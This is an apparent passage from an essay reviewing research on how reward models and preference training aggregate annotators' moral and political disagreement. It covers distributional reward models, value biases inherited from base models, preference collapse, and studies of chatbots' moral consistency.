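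However, a developer couldn't judge a dataset by a single r² value. One version of the method gave 0.53 for the mixed data, while the other gave 0.53 for the harmless half alone. A value of 0.89 also doesn't necessarily mean that annotators nearly all agreed about helpfulness, because an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons matched only 72.6 per cent of annotators' choices on new ones. The measure is more useful for comparing datasets under one version of the method.

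When a reward model predicts a spread of scores for each reply, developers can score the reply by the low end. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the first percentile, the value that 99 per cent of the distribution lies above. In the bell-curve version, this reduced the share of test pairs in which the harmful reply scored higher from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent, and agreement on helpfulness fell from 68.4 to 66.4 per cent. In the other version, the share fell from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent and agreement stayed at 66.2 per cent. The ordinary combined model scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1 per cent of pairs. Both versions did worse than that when scored by their means, so the improvement came from using the low end.

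When replies are scored by the low end, a very low score on any one standard can nearly rule a reply out. That suits harmful requests, where a reply shouldn't rank first because it is very helpful to the wrong person. It is harder to defend in the daughter's case. If each camp strongly objects to the other's favourite, reporting and silence both score very low. Urging the father to confess would then rank first and giving no advice second, although the ordinary loss ranked giving no advice last or nearly last. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid whatever some group detests, which could lead to the noncommittal replies of a moral pidgin.

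The method did less well on real disagreement between people. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the bell-curve version scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2 at identifying strongly split pairs. It matched 53 and 57 per cent of annotators' choices, while ordinary reward models matched 65 to 68 per cent. The researchers then changed the training so that the network also learned from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences. This raised its agreement with annotators to the level of ordinary reward models and its detection scores to 0.62 and 0.58. Another model, which predicts how many people will give a reply each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These gains depend on labels that record how strong people's preferences are.

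### Whose opinions the scores favour

If a reward model separates the scores of opposing answers as widely on disputed questions as on settled ones, it matters whose side it favours. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, each pair matched on topic and similar in style, and scored them with three public reward models. All three gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The gap was widest in the largest model, though the models also differed in training data and method.

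The political lean of the scores varied by topic. In a regression on the scores, left-leaning statements had their largest leads on climate change and animal rights, at about 1.4 points each, while right-leaning statements led by about 0.1 on taxation. This mixture isn't evidence of incoherence, since someone who wants both strong climate policy and low taxes may hold a coherent view. But the scores could have come out this way even if nobody held that combination of views.

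Reward models can also lean left without learning from annotators' political preferences. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones, using facts from science, Wikipedia and everyday life, after removing the few political items they found. The models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset. The researchers tested whether false statements and right-leaning ones share features of wording, such as more negations. They found signs of this in only one of the four datasets and did not determine the cause. A reward model's scores on a disputed question therefore may not reflect how its annotators voted.

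Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with answers to American opinion surveys, on topics from science to personal relationships. Elle used each model to score every possible answer to each question, converted the scores into percentages with the exponential formula from the Bradley–Terry model, and then measured how far these percentages were from the actual answers of 60 social groups. How close they were overall depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups from closest to farthest was similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship groups.

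The people whose answers the models matched best came from the American South and had less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with a left-wing lean. Two of Fulay's three models, UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, come from families that Elle also tested. But Fulay and colleagues compared one statement's score with another's, whereas Elle compared a full set of percentages with all of a group's answers. When a model's score gaps are small, it gives every answer nearly the same percentage, and the closest match will be whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever its members believe. That would also explain why groups with more extreme politics ranked low, since their members presumably agree with one another more. Elle's rankings may therefore reflect how divided a group is as well as what its members think.

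Elle also tried supplying some of the missing context before each question. The prompt described a member of a group, told the model to answer as one, or included a survey question about the trait that defines the group, along with its answer. The effects were small, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the added context. This makes sense if the training data never linked such descriptions to choices, because the models could not have learned what the descriptions imply. Most of Elle's data date from the third quarter of 2024.

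### Evidence from 2026

Two newer studies come closer to examining disagreement about values, though neither tests a large reward model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In 42.6 per cent of the 950 split posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

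Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two people disagreed about whether a post was offensive or hateful, their highlights overlapped about as much as those of people who agreed, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. They saw the same evidence but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. Quirk's point about shared maxims also applies to condemning hatred. With three labels per post, Muhumuza and colleagues can't rule out that some of the disagreements were noise.

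Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model. One learned from majority labels, another from the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and the last had a separate output for each of 106 annotators. All three matched the majority label on 80 to 83 per cent of agreed posts and 55 to 58 per cent of split ones. The paper treats this drop as the main failure, but it's not obvious that a classifier should match a two-to-one vote as often as a unanimous one. The classifiers' confidence in their wrong answers is more informative. When the majority-label classifier got a split post wrong, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the classifier trained on proportions and 0.50 for the one with separate outputs. The researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that reward models trained on aggregated choices may be overconfident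 in the same way.

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, tested whether predicted probabilities are equally reliable for different values. They grouped HH comparisons by the value each involved and plotted predicted against actual choices within each group. A slope of 1 means the predictions are reliable, a slope below 1 means they are too confident, and a slope above 1 means they aren't confident enough. A small reward model with no information about values had an average slope of 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across groups, so it was slightly underconfident overall, and by different amounts for different values. A model that also received the value group had an average slope of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. It was only slightly more accurate, at 64 per cent compared with 61 per cent for the ordinary model.

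Values mattered much more in ValuePrism than in HH. ValuePrism contains about 31,000 situations with labels for whether a consideration supports or opposes an act. When the labels were grouped by ten broad values, a classifier trained on majority labels had a calibration slope of 0.42, which indicates severe overconfidence. Information about the value behind each label raised the slope to 0.98 and the area under the ROC curve from 0.72 to 0.89. Part of this improvement comes from the setup, because each label comes with a reason, which the method classifies before predicting the label. Still, the contrast with HH suggests that ordinary preference data may understate how badly a single prediction fits moral disagreement.

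### Applying the disagreement test

The models that Zhang and colleagues trained fail the disagreement test if judged by the size of their score gaps, even when they were trained on every label.

A predicted spread does somewhat better, but it doesn't distinguish moral disagreement from any other kind. One of the divisive prompts in MultiPref asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the replies could have as wide a spread as replies about hitting a pet. Moral and safety questions may be more common among the most divisive prompts. Zhang and colleagues used the model that predicts ratings to rank the prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark, by how likely their replies were to receive both the lowest and the highest rating. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 had one reply that complied and one that refused, a kind of split that made up only 4 or 5 per cent of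 the researchers' original samples. A developer could use such a ranking to find contested cases, but people would still have to read them to learn what the dispute is about.

Reward models may avoid taking sides indirectly, by favouring replies that lay out the dispute. The closest evidence on this comes from language models prompted to act as judges. On vague prompts, one such judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to replies that asked the user to clarify. When annotators had disagreed over a pair of refusals, the judge preferred the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77 per cent of the time and the other 12 per cent. This fits the pidgin described earlier, but the judge also preferred refusals that took a clear position by criticising the user's request or values, by 65 per cent to 25.

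None of these comparisons tests a balanced reply against a one-sided one on a moral question. A test could use the case of the teacher whose friend bullies students, with one reply that advises reporting, one that advises silence and one that explains why people disagree, all similar in length and tone. It would also need questions on which people agree, such as whether it is wrong to torture innocents for fun. If a reward model gives its highest score to a balanced survey of opinion there too, its preference for balance is not evidence that it has learned where people disagree.

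## What the pretrained model contributes to the scores

The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained only on statements of fact still leaned left. So part of what a reward model favours may come from something other than its annotators' consensus or an average of their standards, possibly the base model.

Developers keep almost all of the base model when they turn it into a reward model, and annotators' comparisons then determine only some of its scores. Suppose no annotator has to choose between a reply that praises independence and one that praises family ties. Many sets of scores will fit the recorded choices equally well, some with the independence reply higher and some with the family reply higher. The set that training produces depends partly on what the network had already learned from predicting text.

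### Scoring one word at a time

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such leanings by asking ten public reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token (word, word fragment or symbol) in its vocabulary as the reply. That vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in Google's Gemma 2 models and about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3 models. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same comparisons, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

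A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measured the difference with two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One lists words for agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "ability"), and for communion, which covers relationships ("family", "friendship"). The other sorts moral words under authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Scoring a whole vocabulary takes a lot of computing, so here the researchers scored only the dictionary words. They used 54 versions of the question with the ten models. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

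The six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did when the question asked for the best thing, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to familiar words would rank them high for both questions. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 on Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread. Christian and colleagues call this a medium effect. If the ranks followed bell curves, a rank drawn from the family that ranked a type of word higher would beat one drawn from the other family about 61 per cent of the time, so the two families' ranks overlap a good deal.

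Llama also leans towards agency only relative to Gemma. The ten highest-scoring tokens of the Llama-based models included, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Those of the Gemma-based models included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words.

The results on moral words are less clear. As answers to "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed for "the worst thing". The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction for both questions, and the difference on fairness was not statistically significant for the worst thing. If Llama-based models rank "obedience" higher than Gemma-based ones do as both the best thing and the worst thing, that is little evidence that they value it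 more.

Model size could in principle also explain the difference, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### The same leaning in the language models

Christian and colleagues next examined the language models themselves, starting with small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. They ranked 82 nouns by how likely each model was to give them as the answer, and found the same split between agency and communion, with the same reversal for the worst thing. The pattern appeared in both the pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had already trained to follow requests. The instruction-tuned versions could have picked up the preferences of whoever supplied the data for that training, but the pretrained versions had not been through it, so their leaning must have come from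 pretraining.

To compare two models over the whole vocabulary, the researchers worked out what kind of reward would turn Gemma into Llama. In theory, a word's reward is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give it. In practice, this measure picks out junk that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the word's average probability:

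reward = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. A word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million now counts for almost nothing (about 0.000003), whereas one that rises from 10 to 60 per cent gets 0.63. "Freedom" came first. "Love" came second to last, above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the calculation for 21 pairs of models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all of them, and the gap tended to grow with model size, so it isn't a quirk of small models.

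### Training on identical comparisons

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings and the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever.

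When the two models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, then stopped narrowing before training was half done.

Training on the comparisons did change both models. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" in its ranking and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "compromises" and lowered "accuracy". Their rankings moved closer together, as one would expect if the ranking that best fit the data lay between them. The remaining gap can't have come from the data, which were the same for both.

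More data reduced the difference. The researchers trained further pairs of models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, and concluded that about 100,000 or more were needed to mitigate the difference. The source of the data mattered little. PRISM would be far too small by that standard, while HH and Community Alignment would be large enough.

However, the figure may not carry over to other base models or training methods. In further runs, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion words even more than Gemma-based ones did, and the gap between Qwen and Llama remained after 106,000 comparisons. During the Skywork run, the gap seemed, if anything, to widen. Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve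 the network's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve more of the base model's leanings. The result therefore doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few for ordinary training.

The 100,000 comparisons also include every kind, and perhaps only a few thousand would concern contested cases, where the base model's leaning may matter most. If annotators divide evenly between two replies, unlimited data would give both the same score whatever the base model. But with a few comparisons spread over many prompts, a reply that started with a higher score could easily keep it.

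Something similar happens in chat models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and trained copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. They then trained each copy again on a new mixture. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. After DPO on an even mixture, the copies stayed close to their earlier leaning. The most partisan copies returned to neutral only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the other party. This is partly due to DPO's design. It measures preferences relative to the starting model, so evenly split comparisons produce no overall push away from it. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the copies simply to reproduce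 the new answers, a roughly even mixture removed the leaning.

### From words to verdicts

People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and reward models learn mostly from replies of several sentences. Unusual formats can change their scores a great deal. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of how reward models handle social and moral test items, found that five models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 on questions about utilitarianism in one format and between 0.69 and 0.79 in another. Christian and colleagues reply that their results held across 54 wordings, and that a search for high-scoring replies of several tokens produced similar patterns. But the wordings are all close variants of one question.

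The controlled runs also used only small models and had them rank words rather than judge contested cases. It would be hard to predict from the rank of "freedom" whether a reward model prefers the reply that tells the teacher to report her friend. Someone could defend reporting as courage or care for the students, and silence as loyalty or minding one's own career.

No other team seems to have repeated the runs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that changing only the base model, with the same small dataset, significantly changed how well reward models performed, but it did not measure their values.

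The closest independent evidence on values concerns chat models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a politeness test from psychology. In one story, a speaker privately rates someone's cake from one to five stars, and the chat model picks which of eight phrases the speaker would say. People who want to be both honest and kind about a terrible cake tend to say something like "not amazing". The researchers used many of the model's choices to estimate how much weight it gives to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across.

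Eight chat models were trained, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen and Llama), two comparison datasets (UltraFeedback and HH) and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback produced more informative models than HH did, but neither dataset closed the gap between the two base models, and Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout. In the reward models too, most of the change came early and the gap didn't close.

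*Value Drifts* (2025) also found that training on comparisons rarely realigns a chat model's values. It traced those values mainly to supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example replies, so a reward model may inherit values from this stage as well as from pretraining.

The two studies agree less on what the base models favour. Among Christian and colleagues' reward models, the Qwen-based ones leaned furthest towards communion, but in the politeness test Qwen generally gave kindness less weight than Llama did. The tasks differed, since being kind about a cake isn't the same as ranking "love" highly, and so did the sizes of the models. Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to infer how a model will settle a particular conflict from the words it ranks highly.

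### Learners who hear inconsistent speech

Research on creoles has long considered the idea that learners add something to what they learn from. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught a small invented language to adults and to children of about six. In one version, a word that worked like "the" accompanied nouns 60 per cent of the time, with no rule for when. Of the seven children who learned this version, five made it regular, one by always using the word and four by never using it. Most adults reproduced the mixture, 23 of 27 in a first experiment and two of four in the experiment with children. These groups are small, and Chen and Schuler (2022) caution that children don't always regularise what they hear. Adults also regularise sometimes, as Kocab, Ziegler and Snedeker (2019) found in *It takes a village*. When one speaker supplied all the sentences,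 adults reproduced a mixture of two word orders. When several speakers supplied the same total number, the adults' output became more regular and shifted strongly towards putting the verb last. When each speaker supplied more sentences, adults again reproduced the mixture.

Kocab and colleagues' result resembles the training runs in one respect, since the learners' own bias showed when they had little input from each of many people and faded as the input grew. But the training runs didn't test whether a reward model is more regular than its data. Liu and colleagues' chat models offer closer evidence, because they favoured the larger group's answers by more than its share of the data on the questions their training covered. Unlike a child, a base model has already read an enormous amount of moral argument, so it is more like an adult who arrives with a native language. In the early days of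 Hawaiian Creole, Japanese speakers sometimes put the verb last and Filipino speakers sometimes put it first, as in their own languages. The leanings of Llama and Gemma look more like these habits than like the rules that children make up.

A contribution from the learner doesn't by itself rule out a moral creole, because learners help shape ordinary creoles too. Linguists disagree about how much of a creole's grammar comes from the adults' native languages, from universal tendencies or from children, but on all of these accounts learners play a part.

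Some of the pretrained model's contributions make the scores worse. In *When regularization gets it wrong* (2018), six-year-olds learned a language in which the choice between two words depended partly on meaning. Adults learned this connection, but the children missed it and used the words more uniformly. Similarly, a base model might lead a reward model to miss an exception that annotators were making for good reason. The reward model's scores would then be worse than the annotators' judgments, despite being more consistent.

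The base model also differs from children who regularise a creole, because the children go on to speak the language they have changed, while the base model's leaning isn't any annotator's own. Annotators usually have no say in which base model the developer uses. If the developer switched from Gemma to Llama, the same annotator choices could produce different scores.

A developer could check for this by training reward models from several base models on the same comparisons. If the verdict on a contested case changes with the base model, the annotators' choices can't have decided it. A verdict that stays the same is more likely to come from the annotators, but it could still come from pretraining, because most base models are trained on much of the same text.

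## The moral answers of models trained on the scores

A chat model trained on the scores with reinforcement learning can end up giving one reply much more often than another with nearly the same score. How often it gives each reply also depends on its habits before this training.

### From scores to frequencies

If developers trained only for high scores, the chat model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually a base model that has already learned to imitate example replies. Training then tries to maximise

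average score − (1/β) × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chat model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The number β sets how much the scores count relative to the penalty. For a model that can assign any probabilities and reaches the maximum, the exact solution is the rule from Halpern and colleagues that the example of the brother's promise used:

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(β × r(a)) / Z.

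Here π₀(a) and π(a) are the probabilities of reply a before and after training, and Z does the rescaling. When we compare two replies, Z cancels:

π(a) / π(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) × exp(β × (r(a) − r(b))).

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators think the teacher's chatbot should tell her to report her friend, and 40 think it should tell her to keep quiet. As with the earlier 60-to-40 split, the first reply scores 0.41 higher, and exp(0.41) is about 1.5. The table shows how often the trained model tells her to report if these are the only two possible replies.

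| β | "Report" at 50% before training | "Report" at 25% before training | "Report" at 1% before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 33% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 72% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 95% | 37% |

Only the top left cell matches the annotators' judgments. Further down that column, the minority's reply almost disappears, although those judgments are unchanged. In the last column, the majority's reply stays rare even at a β of 10 because the starting model hardly ever wrote it.

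Strong training also magnifies the chance differences in sampling that affect the Borda count. In the tax example, the reply that urges the father to confess scored 0.53, and the reply that tells the daughter to report him scored 0.03. If all four replies are equally common at the start, the urging reply makes up 40 per cent of the trained model's answers at a β of 1 and 99 per cent at a β of 10. If the reply that gives no advice is left out, the reporting reply has the highest score, by less than 0.03, and the urging reply's share at a β of 10 falls to about 33 per cent.

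Real training stops before it reaches the exact solution, so these figures show the direction in which it pushes.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the near disappearance of a minority's preferences from a model's output. In its first example, 51 per cent of annotators prefer one reply, and a model that maximises the score with no penalty gives that reply every time.

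Their main argument is that the KL penalty, which is supposed to prevent such extremes, still lets the trained model misrepresent the annotators. This happens even when the reward model represents them perfectly and β is 1, unless the starting model gave both replies the same probability. If the starting model gives a reply a probability of zero, the trained model does too, whatever the reply's score, because the score only multiplies the starting probability. Other penalties of the same general family do not fix this. This kind of collapse can eliminate a majority's preferred reply as easily as a minority's, because it depends on which reply the starting model made more likely, not on how many annotators preferred each one.

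To see whether starting models favor one reply over another strongly enough for this to matter, Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B on the HH comparisons. They sampled two replies to each prompt and calculated how likely the starting model was to write one rather than the other. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's predicted preferences were much more evenly spread.

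The experiment compared individual texts, so this result doesn't show how often a whole moral position disappears. A chatbot can tell the teacher to report her friend in thousands of different wordings, so the advice can be common even if each wording is extremely unlikely. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that length is partly responsible for the result, since each extra word multiplies a reply's probability by another fraction and makes a long reply less likely than a short one.

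Xiao and colleagues also propose a different penalty, which rewards variety and should make the frequency of each reply match the reward model's predictions. In their tests it reduced the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where zero is a perfect match. With a perfect match, the chatbot would still sometimes give the minority's view, but this would not amount to a shared morality. It would tell 60 per cent of teachers to report and 40 per cent to keep quiet, and no teacher would learn from her own answer that people disagree.

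### The same model before and after chat training

A finished chatbot's moral answers have many possible sources, including value differences that reward models inherit from pretraining, written principles, AI-generated labels and training to refuse dangerous requests. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) lists the different training methods behind models from five laboratories but does not attribute any model's moral preferences to its method. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training gives better evidence of that stage's effects.

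*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several chat models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. People tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, a tendency called omission bias, and the models showed it more strongly than the participants did. In later studies, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", whichever action that implied. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model biased towards "no" gives that answer both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it instead of helping.

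Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chat version had both biases and the pretrained version had neither. Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, also had neither, so further training does not always produce the biases. Something in the chat training probably did, but that training combines imitation of example replies, preference comparisons and practice in refusing, and comparing the three versions can't show which of these was responsible. Cheung and colleagues claim only "some evidence" that chat training induces the biases.

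Two "no" answers about the roommate contradict each other, and people did not show this pattern, so neither a moral creole nor an average of human verdicts explains it. The stronger omission bias, however, could come from averaging followed by amplification. If 60 per cent of annotators preferred the reply that recommends inaction, a β of 5 would lead the model to recommend inaction in 88 per cent of its answers. Refusal training could have the same effect, since a model that has learned to decline risky requests may also learn to advise against risky acts. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure omission bias in the annotators and the reward model as well.

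*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates the training stages that Cheung and colleagues had to treat as one, using OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish versions from several points in its training. The study compares the option the model judges to be right with the option it picks when the prompt puts it in the position of the person acting. There was already a gap of 0.015 between judging and acting after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then moved the model towards the more advantageous option by only 0.011, even when nothing was at stake.

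The base model also gave the rule-breaking option more probability when acting than when judging, by 4.1 percentage points. The study does not treat this figure as comparable with the later ones, because a base model can't use the chat format and needs a different prompt. On this measure, though, preference training changed the model's conduct very little. The finding concerns the difference between judging and acting, so it doesn't show whether the judgments are consistent with one another.

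### Consistency under opposed framings

Chat training can also make answers more consistent. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) measures consistency with about 115,000 pairs of prompts generated from the sections of Wikipedia articles that describe controversies. One prompt might ask a model to explain why sweatshops harm workers, and the other to explain why they are a necessary part of economic development. A language model then judges whether the two replies express the same view, on a scale from 0 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement. A model that refuses one prompt gets 50 for the pair, and one that refuses both gets 100.

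GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 7.4 as a base model and 34.4 as a chat model without extended reasoning. The base model's score is at the bottom of the usable scale, since the judge gave an average of 8.1 to replies constructed to contradict each other and 81.5 to replies constructed to agree. By the benchmark's formula, refusals contribute only about 3 of the chat model's 34.4 points, so it must have learned something else that makes its replies agree more often, such as questioning the view that a prompt asks it to defend.

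This counts against the idea that a base model has a coherent morality which annotators then scramble. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model reproduces the full range of opinions in its training text, which would explain why the base model argues for whichever side the prompt requests. The chat model still often does this. That isn't necessarily a moral failing, since a debating coach could write speeches for both sides without contradicting herself. The comparison also covers only one model family and doesn't separate the effects of different parts of the chat training.

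Among the finished models, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.5. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but these explain little of Sonnet 4's lead. Its score is still about 69 if the formula leaves out every pair with a refusal. Sonnet 4 may have gained more from replying that it lacked information, which it did for both prompts in 15 per cent of pairs. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on written principles, so the consistency may come from those principles rather than from agreement among annotators.

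Gupta and colleagues had a language model rate how prominent issues were, and several of the models they tested were more consistent on the more prominent ones. They suspect that developers concentrate on prominent issues when collecting training data. Someone competent in a moral language should be able to apply it to cases they have never discussed, so a model that is consistent on famous controversies but less so on obscure ones may have learned a list of positions instead of a moral language. However, prominent issues also appear more often in pretraining text, which could produce the same pattern.

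### What further training can change

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) helps separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. It compares seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, examining the numbers each network computes as it reads passages about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All seven base models produced distinguishable patterns for all five categories. Later training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others, in ways that varied between model families, but it did not create them. Training on annotators' choices therefore starts with a network that can already distinguish an appeal to loyalty from an appeal to fairness. That training might change how much weight each appeal gets, but the study doesn't measure this in the models' verdicts.

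*MoralReason* (2025) trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using only reinforcement learning, with a reward that favoured answers from one chosen moral theory. Rewarding utilitarian answers (based on consequences) or deontological answers (based on duties) moved the model towards the chosen theory and away from the others on dilemmas unlike those in training. Rewarding virtue ethics brought no improvement, and the model's score for that theory fell during training. *MoralReason* infers that the base model already leaned towards virtue ethics, but a failure of the training method might produce the same result.

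Reinforcement learning can evidently teach a model a consistent standard when the reward contains one. The rewards in this experiment did not come from people who disagreed, so it is still unclear how a model will judge new cases when the reward combines several standards.

### Refusals and wording

A chatbot's moral answers may seem incoherent for reasons unrelated to conflicting annotators. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, saving the five requires pushing a person in front of the trolley. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) put both cases to four OpenAI models in several wordings, 100 times each.

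When the prompt only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered "yes" 14 per cent of the time. Another 69 per cent of its answers were refusals or gave no clear verdict, so the low figure does not reflect a moral objection to pulling the lever. When the prompt described the situation, GPT-4o answered "yes" every time. In the footbridge case, it said "no" at least 97 per cent of the time in every wording. Many people also accept pulling the lever and reject pushing someone off the footbridge, and a principle against using a person as a means could justify both verdicts. Apart from the refusals, GPT-4o's answers look coherent, and they would fit a shared moral language or a simple majority equally well.

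The reasoning model o3's answers to the footbridge dilemma are harder to justify, because they depended on whether the prompt named the dilemma or described it. When the prompt only named it, o3 answered "no" 40 per cent of the time and "yes" 5 per cent. When the prompt described it, o3 answered "yes" 43 per cent of the time and "no" at most 27 per cent. No moral standard makes the right act depend on this difference, so the change fits neither a shared moral language nor an average of human standards.

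Another model, GPT-4o-mini, called pushing permissible 92 per cent of the time but almost never advised it. The two answers are consistent, since people may think an act permissible and still advise against it.

Himmelreich tested no base models, so the study can't show which stage of training made the answers sensitive to wording. Some of the variation may not come from training. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days, although the model version was the same. Himmelreich thinks OpenAI may have changed the safety filters or other software around it.

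The form of the answer also matters. In a yes-or-no question, the moral verdict, the word "yes" and its place in the list of options normally go together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them separately in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The largest apparent biases towards one answer came almost entirely from the word and its position. By contrast, some of the newest models passed the usual test of reversing the question but still favoured the affirmative verdict itself. When models stated their decisions in free text instead, the results agreed well with a separate graded measure of their views (median correlation 0.87). The bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found may therefore reflect the yes-or-no format more than moral standards, though Huang tested different models.

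### Distance from the public's average

If the scores passed on an average of the public's moral standards, chatbots should condemn different kinds of wrongdoing about as severely as the public does. Kirgis (2025) tested this in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, using 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour that a nationally representative sample of Americans had rated for an earlier study. Each act violates one moral foundation. An employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty, for example, and a boy who laughs at an amputee on the subway violates care. Twenty-one models from six companies rated how wrong each act was, from 0 to 4.

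The models ranked the foundations by severity in roughly the same order as the public. But they generally judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The difference was largest for loyalty. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the public's ratings than smaller or earlier ones.

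These results don't fit an average of American opinion. They could fit an average of the annotators' opinions if the annotators were unlike the public, and groups of annotators do tend to be more educated. The models could also have learned one group's standard, since American liberals typically give more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty and authority. Such a standard may be consistent without being a compromise between groups. The survey did not test whether people who care a great deal about loyalty could use the models' verdicts and correct them, which is the relevant question for a moral creole.

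Models from the same company resembled each other. Kirgis considers this consistent with an effect of fine-tuning and preference training, but says his study can't show whether the cause is pretraining or later training. Companies reuse pretraining data as well as annotators, so the resemblance is weak evidence for either over the other. He also suggests that training models to be honest may have an effect, since loyalty often requires people to keep quiet about something, as in the case of the teacher and her friend.

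### The same verdict for different reasons

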